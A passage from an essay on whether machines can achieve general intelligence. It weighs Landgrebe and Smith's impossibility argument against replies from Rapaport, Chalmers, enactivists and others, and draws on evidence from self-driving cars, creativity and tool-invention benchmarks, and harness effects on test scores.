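The premise that intelligence requires coping with an open environment is hard to dispute if "coping" means what animals do. Animals cope with some surroundings and not others, as the housefly shows. The premise that open environments consist of complex systems also seems right, but it leaves out that people have deliberately made much of a street or a shop regular.

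The premise that a machine needs a model of its environment is much less secure. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023) discusses the later book-length version of the argument. A reader's comment on the review objects that if mathematics makes a task impossible for a computer, it also makes the task impossible for a human, yet humans evidently cope.

Landgrebe and Smith can answer that the brain is not a computer and doesn't work by calculating with a model. This explains how people manage, but it means conceding that an agent, such as an ant, can cope with complex surroundings without an adequate model of them.

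Landgrebe and Smith say that engineers have to specify mathematically what a machine does, and that even a trained neural network is an algorithm. GPT-3, for instance, is an algorithm with about 175 billion parameters. But engineers can specify a machine without being able to predict its surroundings. A thermostat follows a simple rule, turning the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Nobody can predict every draught or every time someone will open a window, but the thermostat still keeps the room warm because it responds to temperature changes after they happen. It controls only one variable, so it is no evidence of general intelligence, but it shows that an agent can control part of a complex system without being able to predict the whole.

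When an agent does need to predict, it may need to predict only a short time ahead. Landgrebe and Smith stress that errors in models of complex systems grow exponentially. Suppose a car's estimate of where a pedestrian will be is off by 5 centimetres and the error doubles every second. After ten seconds the error is 51 metres, which makes the prediction useless, but after three seconds it is only 40 centimetres. A car that can stop within three seconds and remeasures the pedestrian's position ten times a second never has to rely on the ten-second prediction. This doesn't help when a child runs out from behind a parked van, but the car can slow down near parked vans, as a careful driver does.

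A system that learns during use can also adapt when its environment changes. Suppose a bus journey takes 20 minutes until roadworks raise it to 35. A fixed model keeps predicting 20 and is wrong by 15 minutes every day. A model that moves its prediction halfway towards each day's result is wrong by 15 minutes on the first day, then by 7.5, 3.75 and 1.9, without any information about the roadworks. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), point out that even "self-learning" models behave deterministically once engineers have trained and deployed them. The second model is deterministic too, because it always applies the same rule, but it still adjusts its predictions to the new journey time.

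The bus learner's designer had told it to track journey times, but in an open environment an agent also has to find out for itself what is worth tracking. No theorem shows whether machines can do this in general. The XLand agent that turned a slab into a ramp made a small discovery of this sort, though only in a world with very few kinds of object.

### Rapaport on difficulty and impossibility

The 2023 book puts more weight on the brain than on the environment. Landgrebe and Smith argue there that the only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. They say this requires a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour, and that the brain is too complex to model this way. They compare the hope of building such a machine to that of building a perpetual motion machine.

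They also distinguish three senses of "impossible". Something is technically impossible if today's technology can't do it, physically impossible if it would break a law of physics, and mathematically impossible if mathematics rules out a solution. They mainly intend the mathematical sense. This is a bolder claim than the one in their 2021 paper, where they allowed that suitable methods might appear if mathematics and physics were fundamentally transformed.

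Their colleague at the University at Buffalo, the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, replies in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023) that they have shown only that nobody knows how to do it yet. He contrasts their case with the halting problem, the problem of writing a program that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop. If such a program existed, a programmer could use it to write a second program that checks whether it will itself stop, then runs forever if the answer is "stops" and stops if the answer is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the first program cannot exist. Landgrebe and Smith offer no proof of this kind about complex systems. They appeal instead to the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever arrive. Rapaport responds that hunter-gatherers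 could not have imagined calculus either, so our inability to imagine the mathematics does not show that it will never be developed.

Rapaport also denies that anyone needs to emulate a brain. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means going through the same steps, from simulating it, which only means getting the same results. A pocket calculator simulates a child doing sums but doesn't emulate one. He thinks a machine would have general intelligence if its results fell within the range of human ability.

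The model also doesn't have to be complete. Every useful model leaves things out. In an example Rapaport takes from the physicist Frank Wilczek, knowing the position of every atom in a hot-air balloon would only distract the balloonist. *Your Book Review* illustrates the difficulty of emulation with the roundworm. Biologists have mapped all the connections between its 302 neurons and still can't model its behaviour. This is strong evidence against copying a human brain soon, but not against building something that works differently.

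Landgrebe and Smith reply that Rapaport misreads them, because their argument does not rely on perfection. They say that nobody can model, even approximately, how a foraging parrot masters a situation it has never met. The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) likewise explains that the models they call "adequate and synoptic" need only make predictions accurate enough for the task.

This shows that they don't demand perfection, but it also weakens the claim of impossibility. Whether a prediction is accurate enough depends on the task. A weather forecast is good enough for deciding whether to carry an umbrella tomorrow but useless for choosing a wedding date next year, although the atmosphere is equally complex in both cases. So the complexity of a system can't by itself show that a machine will fail to deal with it, because that also depends on what the machine is supposed to do.

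In a podcast interview summarised in *Show Notes for Episode 3*, one of the hosts raised a similar point with Landgrebe, that aeroplanes outperform birds even though they don't fly like them. Landgrebe thinks language models pick up surface regularities and sound intelligent without grasping meaning in open contexts. He may be right about understanding, but if intelligence is the capacity to solve complex problems, a machine's lack of understanding matters only where it causes the machine to fail.

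### Chalmers's argument from evolution

The philosopher David Chalmers argues in the opposite direction, from the fact that intelligence has already arisen once without a designer. Landgrebe and Smith give his argument in this form:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then people can produce AI before long.
3. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

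Landgrebe and Smith accept that evolution produced intelligence but deny that people can therefore do the same. Evolution worked without a plan, through an immense series of mostly chance events driven by the urge of living things to survive and reproduce. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody knows how to build that urge into a machine or how to recreate evolutionary pressure outside highly artificial conditions, such as a Petri dish. They add that anyone who could emulate evolution wouldn't need to, since an intelligent organism is less complex than the process that created it and would be easier to emulate directly.

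Landgrebe and Smith's objection assumes that people would have to repeat what evolution did. Evolution also produced flight, but engineers achieved it without emulating evolution. Researchers have also used selection to produce walkers for obstacle courses and bodies for rough ground, without emulating evolution as a whole. As Landgrebe and Smith would point out, those conditions were highly artificial, and they produced nothing close to general intelligence.

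Chalmers's "before long" is harder to defend. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to get from the first nervous systems to us, and our own existence doesn't show how often such a process succeeds. But the argument counts against Landgrebe and Smith even without a date. Natural selection produced animals that cope with complex surroundings, and it did so without any mathematical model, so at least one process can. To exclude machines, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no process under human control could do the same, including training by trial and error, and their evidence for this is mostly that nobody knew how to do it in 2021.

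### Conversations, bookings and poker

To their credit, Landgrebe and Smith made predictions. In 2021 they wrote that machine learning cannot produce real conversation. A system might get through its next conversation, they said, but it would soon fail in one in a way that showed it couldn't meet basic human expectations. They called it an "unreachable" goal to build a program that responds spontaneously over a longer period, as people do.

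Part of their argument is that no collection of recorded conversations could include every possible one. If there are a thousand sensible replies at each turn, there are a trillion possible conversations after four turns. But there are also about 80 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, and a child can learn to add any of them from a few dozen examples. Learning from examples depends on whether they share a pattern that carries over to new cases, and GPT-2's new sentence structures suggest that they do in language.

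OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the same month the book came out. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, so the prediction has failed in its plain sense. A narrower version is still defensible, since models sometimes fail in ways that people rarely do, such as confidently citing a reference they made up.

In *LLMs and practical knowledge*, Smith (2024) says that nothing in the argument has changed since ChatGPT. But he now lists producing and interpreting language among the few intellectual tasks at which narrow AI has succeeded. This is hard to reconcile with the book, which according to Rapaport treats mastery of language as both necessary and sufficient for general intelligence. Smith could reply that mastery takes more than producing and interpreting sentences. He still holds that every conversation is a complex system, and says this is why people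 who reach a chatbot on the phone immediately ask for a human. Callers did react this way to many telephone systems, but people now choose to talk to language models at length.

In a more modest remark, Landgrebe and Smith observed that chatbots, more than fifty years after the first ones appeared, still couldn't book a room or a flight without extra effort from the customer. AI agents can now operate a website and make a booking. This matters less than the progress in conversation, because a flight booking has a short and nearly fixed list of variables, including dates, names, prices and seats, and so by Landgrebe and Smith's own contrast should be one of the easier things to automate.

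Smith has since also predicted that no machine will ever beat people at poker if the players can see each other. He said this in an interview that Kinsella (2025) reproduces in part in *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence*. When the host asked whether the two were 100 percent certain, Smith first answered that it doesn't matter, because people achieve greatness only through bravery, and then made the prediction.

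Two-player poker is a flawed test of open environments because it has a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. A machine that came close to this strategy could ignore its opponent's face. A fairer test would require the machine to win more when it can see its opponent than when it can't.

### A car in San Francisco

Landgrebe and Smith's most useful example is a self-driving car in dense traffic in downtown San Francisco or in the mountain passes around Lake Tahoe. They write that new variables can appear there at any time, as when a flock of birds flies low over the road while a child runs after a ball. They conclude that nobody can sample adequate training data for such situations or define a suitable reward.

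Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, now sells rides in driverless cars in San Francisco. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports state regulator data showing 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial Waymo service at the start of that month. By August, the company's cars had driven 200 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026), a distance that would take someone who drives 12,000 miles a year almost 17,000 years.

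Nobody could have listed in advance everything the cars met on the way. A machine can therefore get through an open environment, at least for this purpose, without a model that contains every variable. Either the available models of traffic are accurate enough for the task, or the task doesn't require accurate models. Both possibilities count against the 2021 argument.

Rapaport's standard is whether self-driving cars have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if some of the accidents are of new kinds, and mileage alone doesn't show that. The rarer a type of accident is, the more miles it takes to compare the two. Suppose that human drivers on the same roads would have one injury crash per million miles and one fatal crash per 100 million. Over 200 million miles, they would have about 200 injury crashes, so a fleet that had only 100 would almost certainly be safer in that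 respect. But human drivers would average only two fatal crashes over that distance. A fleet that was exactly as dangerous would have none about 14 percent of the time, so even a record of no fatal crashes would be weak evidence that the fleet was less deadly.

Landgrebe and Smith set a higher standard. Rapaport quotes them as saying that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that mathematical proof provides, which nobody can have with complex systems. They are probably right that nobody can prove a car safe in every situation that might arise in a city, but nobody can prove this of a human driver either, and we still give people licences. *Your Book Review* suggests reading the whole argument as a case against formal guarantees of safety rather than against AI, which makes it much more convincing.

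As of 2024, a Waymo car that met something unusual could also send a request to a human employee, who looked at live video from the car's cameras and gave it more information. Waymo compares this to phoning a friend and says the software stays in control throughout. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, told Axios that safe driving at scale takes more than better AI, because even the best models still hallucinate. So Waymo's success is not evidence that a single trained network could do the job alone.

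St. Clair (2026), in *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*, reports that Waymo agreed to suspend its San Francisco service from 23 November because heavy rain and exceptionally high tides were expected. Weather is one of Landgrebe and Smith's standard examples of a complex system, and Waymo dealt with it here by avoiding it. Sensible people also stay off flooded roads, but they can usually judge a particular street on the day, whereas Waymo agreed in advance to pause service across the whole city.

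Smith's more recent version of the test is harder. He adopts a list of tasks that the AI critic Gary Marcus predicted AI would not manage by the end of 2025, and says he believes AI will never manage them. One is to drive reliably and without human help in a place the system has never encountered, despite oddities such as hand-lettered signs. Waymo's rides don't meet this condition, because they stay within service areas the company has chosen and have people on call. They also leave out the mountain half of the original example.

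Even a car that passed Smith's test would not be generally intelligent. Brooks has argued that a machine with general intelligence ought to be able to drive. He also cites a forecast by Chris Urmson, the former leader of Google's self-driving project, that driverless cars would join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years. A system that can't learn to drive lacks something that most adults have, but one that learns to drive may be unable to do anything else. Landgrebe and Smith always expected narrow AI to be useful, and a car that can only drive is narrow AI, however open its surroundings are.

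### Rules of thumb

The second edition of Landgrebe and Smith's *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025) keeps the same core argument and extends it to large language models, according to the publisher's page. In a later article, *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, Landgrebe and Smith repeat that predictive models can cover only small portions of reality, because most systems don't behave regularly. They add in the introduction that progress depends on flexible heuristics, or rules of thumb, which let people intervene in the world without describing it exhaustively.

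That is a sensible account of how people cope, and it is close to Rapaport's. It also makes it harder to defend the premise that a machine needs a full model of its environment, because a machine can follow rules of thumb and, like the bus learner, adjust them when they stop working. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that a machine can't become flexible enough in how it finds and changes its rules, which the mathematics of complex systems doesn't establish. They could also argue that living things have a drive to survive and reproduce, and that a machine without such a drive has no reason of its own to cope with anything.

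## The argument that only living things have problems to solve, 1991 to 2026

Some biologists and philosophers argue against machine intelligence mainly on the grounds that machines have no reasons of their own. They hold that a problem exists only for a being with something at stake. A rabbit that can't find water has a problem because it will die without it, but a chess program in a losing position doesn't, because losing makes no difference to it. The people running the program may care, but then the problem is theirs. If this view is right, defining general intelligence as the capacity to solve complex problems excludes programs, because they never have any problems.

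### Self-production and stakes

The idea comes largely from the enactive school of cognitive science, which takes its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), by the biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch. They argued that an organism's own activity determines what its world contains and what matters in it, and rejected the view that the mind builds an internal copy of a ready-made world. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), by Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, gives the example of water, which poses different problems to different organisms. A single-celled paramecium is so small that water is like syrup to it, and it has to drill its way through. A porpoise hardly notices the thickness but needs a streamlined body.

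Varela and the biologist Humberto Maturana had already coined the word autopoiesis for the way organisms produce themselves. A cell's metabolism makes chains that fold into working proteins only under the right chemical conditions. The cell's membrane, which metabolism also produces, maintains those conditions. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that such a system has the goal of keeping itself going, and that nobody gave it this goal. A program doesn't have to do anything to continue existing. Its owner can store it, delete it and load it again, and it will work as well as before.

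The argument also uses the psychologist James Gibson's concept of an affordance, a possibility for action that an object or situation offers a particular agent. A step affords climbing to an adult but not to a baby. Gibson and the enactivists disagree about how much an affordance depends on need. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains that, for Gibson, an object keeps its affordances whatever the perceiver needs at the moment, so a chair affords sitting even to someone who isn't tired. Enactivists add that perceivers always evaluate things in relation to their own interests. Gibson's version is easier to apply to a robot because it depends mainly on what the robot's body can do.

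### The engine block and the coconut

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, combine these ideas into an argument that no algorithm can have general intelligence:

1. Organisms act to keep themselves in existence, so they have goals of their own.
2. Having goals lets them find new affordances, which general intelligence requires.
3. Nobody can list an object's affordances in advance.
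4. An algorithm can work only within a list that someone has given it, openly or implicitly.

Their main example is an engine block. Its designers meant it to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts on one of its corners. Nobody can deduce one of these uses from another. For example, someone who knows that the block is heavy enough to hold down paper can't infer from this that it has a sharp corner.

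Roli and colleagues then imagine a robot that has to open coconuts with only the engine block. Moving at random, it may bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp. But it has no way to determine that these properties matter and the block's position doesn't. If the solution takes several such discoveries, the robot gets no sign of progress until the coconut opens, as with the twenty-switch lock without the clicks.

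### Whether finding a use requires a list

Organisms maintain themselves, which can reasonably be called a goal. It is less clear that having a goal explains the ability to improvise. A bacterium has as much at stake as a crow, but crows use tools to solve problems that take several steps, while bacteria mostly follow evolved mechanisms. Roli and colleagues think bacteria must improvise too, though probably in a much more limited way. The difference must then come from something other than stakes, such as a brain that can learn, and the argument doesn't show that a machine with nothing at stake couldn't have that.

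A machine may not need a list of an object's uses, even if, as seems plausible, nobody can write one. Suppose a robot's program represents a movement as ten positions of its hand, each with six numbers for location and angle and a setting for open or closed. If each number can take a hundred values, there are about 10^123 possible movements. With some of them, the robot would crack a coconut on an engine block, although the programmer never thought of coconuts.

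Roli and colleagues would call this a world of Lego bricks, where the pieces are fixed but can be combined in many ways. They say that a person can cut the bricks up and tape them together, and then no list of pieces is complete. But a robot with a cutter can cut bricks too. Its program still represents only hand positions, yet it produces objects with shapes nobody specified, just as people do everything with the same set of muscles.

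The block's use as a coconut cracker follows from its properties, though not from its use as a paperweight. Roli and colleagues accept that a planning program could find this use if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that such corners break breakable things, and that coconuts are breakable. A person who thought of cracking a coconut this way would presumably know the same three things.

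They respond to the objection that modern systems learn such facts by arguing that learning has limits too. The designers choose the data and the measure of success, so the list is still there implicitly. But one of their own examples, a number puzzle, suggests that this limit can be loose. The puzzle makes no sense as algebra but is easy for anyone who counts the closed loops in the digits. In a puzzle of this kind, 8809 would give 6, because each 8 has two loops and the 0 and the 9 have one each. A program that stores 8 only as a quantity can't find this rule, but a network that receives pictures of the digits could learn it, although nobody gave it a variable for loops.

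Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's inputs entirely determine its outputs, so that nothing it does comes from its own internal history. A commenter on the LessWrong forum, under *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, objects that a language model's weights are such a history. This seems right, since two models with different training respond differently to the same question. But having a history doesn't give a system a stake in what happens to it. A diary, for example, has a history but no stake.

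The remaining dispute is about what counts as new. The hide-and-seek agents found that they could ride on boxes, which their designers had not foreseen. Roli and colleagues reply that such surprises show only the limits of human foresight, because the behaviour followed from the program. By this standard, nothing a program does could count as new, so no experiment could count against their view. They therefore need a separate reason to think that organisms do something no program could.

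That reason comes from the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, who argued that no model can capture everything an organism might do. In *The Cyborg Myth*, an essay based on a talk he gave in February 2026, Jaeger attributes this limit to the circular way a cell's processes produce one another. He compares this circularity to the phrase "the biggest fish in the pond", which picks out a fish by reference to a group that includes it. Because of the circularity, he says, nobody can define all the states a cell might enter. But a program can find the biggest fish by comparing sizes, so a circular definition does not by itself prevent computation.

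Roli and colleagues also make two concessions that weaken the conclusion. They report that researchers have modelled Rosen's diagram of a living system in a computer program, and they accept that anyone can extend a model to include a behaviour it missed, though they say this process will never end. They may be right, but people's knowledge of the world is never complete either, and a machine could be generally intelligent without being able to do everything any organism might do.

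Robotics researchers accept much of the reasoning about affordances but not the conclusion. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023) describes affordances as depending on the agent's body as well as its surroundings, and concludes from this that robots have to learn them for themselves.

### Machines that improvise with objects and invent tools

Psychologists often test creativity by asking for unusual uses of a familiar object, and researchers now give language models the same task. *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?* (2025) used sixteen common objects and told the models that their ideas didn't have to be practical. That makes it a poor test of whether models can find affordances, which are possibilities for action, because a use that wouldn't work isn't one. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusted the weights of small models to make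 their answers more varied. One model proposed hollowing out a book's pages and gluing in strips of wood to make a giant marimba, an idea that scored 1.12 for originality and −0.42 for utility.

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *CreativityBench*. They built a database of about 4,000 objects, with their parts, properties and possible uses, and generated 14,000 tasks from it. In a typical task, someone without a knife has to open a sealed box and could use a key because its tip is rigid and sharp. The ten models tested often chose a plausible object, but their performance fell by more than 60 percent when they also had to identify the right part or property. Increasing model size soon stopped improving performance, and asking models to reason step by step helped little.

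These failures resemble the one that Roli and colleagues predict for their robot, which can't tell which property of the block matters. But the results don't support their explanation. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open model, did better at discovering new tool uses than OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which were stronger at logical reasoning. Since none of these models has anything at stake, something else must explain the difference, probably their training. Stronger models have since appeared. Qian and colleagues also generated the tasks from a database of uses, so the test can't show whether a model would find a use that the database lacks.

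Inventing a tool comes closer to that. In *VLMgineer*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a model that handles both images and text a picture of a simulated robot arm, the simulation's code and a description of a task, but no template or examples of tools. The model proposed several tools, each with several sequences of hand positions for using it. The simulation scored each tool with each of its sequences, and the model altered or combined the best tools and tried again.

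Gao and colleagues tested the system on twelve tasks, and the arm's ordinary gripper failed most of them. They modelled one task, dislodging a cube from a confined space, on the tool use of New Caledonian crows. Roli and colleagues cite the same birds as evidence that organisms can improvise where algorithms can't. The system's designs scored 64.7 percent better on average than designs that people had described to the model in words, and 24.3 percent better than existing tools. It made long, bent shapes for scoring a goal, which let the arm use a simpler movement.

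The comparison with people is weak because only three took part and their designs didn't go through rounds of improvement. The experiment also took place in simulation, with a reward for partial progress on each task, which gave the system feedback that the imagined robot lacked. Still, people specified the goal and how to measure success, and the system produced tools that nobody had listed in advance.

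### Replacing neurons

Functionalists hold that a state is mental because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of. Their best-known thought experiment replaces a person's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job. The roboticist Hans Moravec proposed it in 1988, and David Chalmers developed a version in 1995. If the mind never disappears during the replacement, a mind doesn't need living cells.

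Jaeger objects that this argument assumes what it sets out to prove. A new plank can take over from an old one in a ship because a plank has a fixed job, but a neuron grows, maintains itself and responds to hormones and neighbouring cells as well as to electrical signals. Nobody can therefore be sure that a replacement does everything that matters. Jaeger adds that replacing the parts of a living brain takes time, and nobody can stop the brain while it happens.

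This is a good reply to anyone who treats the thought experiment as a proof, but it doesn't prove the opposite. A device might perform a neuron's important functions even if we don't know all of them. The thought experiment is also about whether a mind or a self survives, and a machine that solved every problem its human original could solve would have the same capacity even if neither did.

### Thinking without senses

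One version of the grounding objection is that thought requires senses and language models have none, so they can't think. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, rejects the first premise. He asks us to imagine a "pure thinker", a being that has never been able to sense anything, not even its own body, but can prove that there are infinitely many primes.

Chalmers argues that if we can coherently imagine such a being, we should accept that it is possible unless we find a specific reason why it isn't. He considers several possible reasons. One is that every concept rests on sensory experience, which is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two". Another is that all thinking depends on the body or physical action, but he thinks the evidence supports this for some thoughts at most.

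A pure thinker would have serious limitations. It couldn't fully grasp what redness, pain or dancing is, and it would understand the outside world mainly as a structure of causes and quantities. Language would help a great deal. A being that read about Barack Obama could think about him, because other people's use of the name connects it to him. Chalmers also notes that two versions of GPT-4, one trained only on text and one also trained on images, scored similarly on standard exams.

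The argument is weakest where it infers that something is possible because we can imagine it. People could once imagine water without hydrogen, but such water is impossible. Jaeger thinks that thought requires self-production in the same hidden way that water requires hydrogen. Chalmers answers that if thinking did have such a hidden essence, a machine without it might still do something very similar, which he calls "schminking", and this would be on a par with thinking. His answer is particularly strong if intelligence is the capacity to solve problems, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on which of the two its author does.

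Chalmers doesn't claim that language models think. His argument also applies better to mathematical problems than to physical ones, such as opening a coconut. A pure thinker could work out that a hard corner might break the shell, but someone else would have to try it.

### Problems in other spaces

Chris Fields and the biologist Michael Levin draw on some of the same thinkers as Jaeger, including Maturana, Varela and Rosen, but reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Competency in Navigating Arbitrary Spaces as an Invariant for Analyzing Cognition* (2022), they define intelligence as skill at navigating a space, meaning any set of states in which some are closer together than others. Examples include ordinary physical space, the possible shapes of a body, and the possible patterns of activity in its genes.

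Their most striking case is a flatworm in water containing barium, which blocks channels that its nerve cells need. The worm's head degenerates, and the tail grows a new head that tolerates barium. Only a handful of genes behave differently in the new head. Flatworms don't encounter barium in the wild, so this particular response can't have evolved. Nor can the cells have tried every combination of genes. If the solution were a change in five genes out of 20,000, there would be about 27 billion billion sets to test. The worm therefore seems to pass Grisogono's test of solving a problem that trial and error would be unlikely to solve, although nobody knows how the worm solves it.

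*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* adds a way to compare degrees of intelligence, using a dog separated from its goal by a fence. A simple system always moves towards the goal and gets stuck. A more intelligent one goes around, even though this takes it further away at first. The same measure could apply to a program in a digital environment, because the space it moves through doesn't have to be physical.

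Fields and Levin say that a theory of intelligence shouldn't depend on what a system is made of or whether it evolved. They also hold that observers define problems, though the system itself can be one of the observers. They treat the claim that a system has a goal as a hypothesis, which is good if it helps people predict and control the system. Jaeger and colleagues believe organisms really are agents, so they reject this approach, which only treats things as if they were agents.

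Fields and Levin's view applies even to very simple devices, such as an implanted insulin pump, which they count as a simple robot navigating a problem space. This is harmless if intelligence comes in degrees, but it means that a machine's intelligence in their sense is weak evidence of general intelligence.

### A capacity and a reason to use it

A locksmith who opens a stranger's door is solving the customer's problem. The locksmith may not care what is behind the door, but the work takes just as much skill, because the lock is equally hard to open whoever wants it open. An enactivist can reply that the locksmith is alive, cares about other things and learned the trade because of them. That is true, but it only explains how the locksmith acquired the skill.

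In a sense, organisms didn't choose their most basic goal, survival, either, since natural selection favoured those that acted to survive. Jaeger answers that an organism sustains this goal through its own activity, while a program's goal depends on its makers. That difference is real, but it concerns whose goal it is, and an assigned goal can be just as hard to reach.

Jaeger has a stronger point about poorly defined problems. Before solving one, an agent has to work out what is relevant, and he holds that nothing is relevant to a program. Yet Jaeger and colleagues say that relevance depends on an agent's goals and on how the situation helps or hinders them. An assigned goal can make things relevant in the same way. A program given the task of shortening a hospital's waiting times still has to define most of the problem itself, by finding out whether beds, staff or the booking system causes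 the delays.

Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) describes the missing ability as judging which problem is relevant to solve. This includes choosing which smaller problems to tackle in pursuit of a goal, which the definition requires because it is part of solving any complex problem. It also includes having a final goal of one's own, which is a reason to use the capacity and which the definition doesn't mention.

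Jaeger would say that this makes it a bad definition. He considers problem solving far too narrow an account of intelligence and instead adopts a list of seven abilities, including setting one's own goals. He accepts that algorithms can outperform people at learning, inference and problem solving in well-defined situations. *The Holon System* (Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel, 2022) takes nearly the opposite position, describing artificial general intelligence as "work on command". It seems better to separate the capacity to solve problems from the reasons for solving them, because a system can have either without much of the other. A bacterium, for example, has a great deal at stake but can solve few kinds of problem.

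Even if general intelligence did require self-direction, machines might be able to direct themselves. Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, argues that people direct themselves partly through feelings and sensations, and that engineers could build mechanisms to play the same roles. Jaeger doubts that present hardware could support this, but he allows that minds might exist in chemistries entirely unlike ours, as long as the system produces and maintains itself, which by his account of life would make it alive.

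## The definition applied to AI systems, 2023 to 2026

If a system can solve problems without having its own reasons to solve them, researchers can test AI systems for that capacity directly, but they first need a definition clear enough to test. Chen judges definitions of intelligence by four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used to clarify the concept of probability. A good scientific definition should be close to ordinary usage, exact, fruitful (useful for finding laws and making measurements) and simple. It can depart from ordinary usage for a good reason, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. Carnap thought it made sense to ask whether such a definition is more satisfactory than the alternatives, but not whether it is correct.

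Chen finds the complex-problem definition perfectly simple but seriously inexact. Slime moulds can find the shortest path through a maze, so solving simple problems isn't enough for intelligence. The definition therefore depends on what counts as "complex", for which there is no agreed threshold.

Carnap's own work suggests a reply. He distinguished concepts that sort things into classes, such as "metal", from comparative ones, such as "warmer". We can tell that one bath is warmer than another without deciding at what temperature water becomes hot. Likewise, we can tell that running a firm is more complex than reading a bus timetable, because it is more complex on all five attributes psychologists use. But to compare a problem that has a thousand fixed variables with one that has five changing ones, we would have to decide which attribute matters more.

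Chen also asks whether an agent that excels at one problem is more intelligent than an agent that does well on many. The word "general" excludes the pure specialist, but it doesn't rank two agents that both have some breadth. Carnap's method helps here too. He argued that people used "probability" for two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both, so he separated them. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly score capability and generality separately. This doesn't produce a single ranking, but we don't need one to compare a sprinter with a decathlete either.

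### The robot suit and the test harness

A robot suit can help an ordinary person solve more problems without making them more intelligent. This is less of a difficulty for the definition if we compare solvers with the same equipment, because a more intelligent person will get more out of the same suit. With AI systems, however, it can be unclear what counts as equipment.

A model takes an interactive test through a harness, the software that passes it information and carries out its actions. Chollet's interactive test, ARC-AGI-3, originally used a harness that discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and eventually removed older actions too. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. GPT-6 Astra, the successor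 to Sol, scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9 percent with the company's own harness, which OpenAI says changes two settings and doesn't specifically target the test.

The harness differs from Chen's robot because it affects memory, not strength or speed. A person who forgot every plan after each move would also do badly, and we would at least partly blame the forgetting. It seems best to apply the definition to the model and harness together and to name the harness. The 99.9 percent score then measures what the whole system can do, while the 62.7 percent score allows a fairer comparison between models.

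Chen's remaining worry, about the definition's fruitfulness, is that as machines improve, people may run out of complex problems whose answers they know and so lose the ability to test the machines. This matters less in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof that no person has found, than in an area like climate policy, where people may disagree about whether a measure worked even after it has taken effect.

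### Difficult problems and complex ones

Several of the most impressive AI results of 2025 and 2026 are on problems that are very difficult but not very complex. The table applies the five attributes to four tests: research-level mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4), freelance projects (the Remote Labor Index), the invention of a training method (InnovationEval), and a simulated office job (Trainee-Bench).

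| Test | Many variables | Connections between them | Change over time | Hidden information | Conflicting goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Often | Yes | No | No | No |
| Remote Labor Index | Yes | Yes | No | A little | Some |
| InnovationEval | Yes | Yes | A little | Yes | Some |
| Trainee-Bench | Yes | Some | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the questions. Each spent a few weeks on a small research project and turned the result into one question whose answer a computer could check. At launch, the best model scored about 5 percent, and Epoch's website suggested that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a corrected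 version and solved the one remaining problem that no earlier model had solved.

These questions easily pass Grisogono's test, since random trial and error would almost never answer them. But nothing changes while the solver thinks, and the only goal is to find the answer. The mathematician has already decided what is worth asking and how to make the answer checkable. The score is excellent evidence that AI can solve difficult problems, but much weaker evidence that it can solve complex ones.

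### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on tasks closer to ordinary work. Its 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients, cover 23 categories of work, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and the average one 28.9. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

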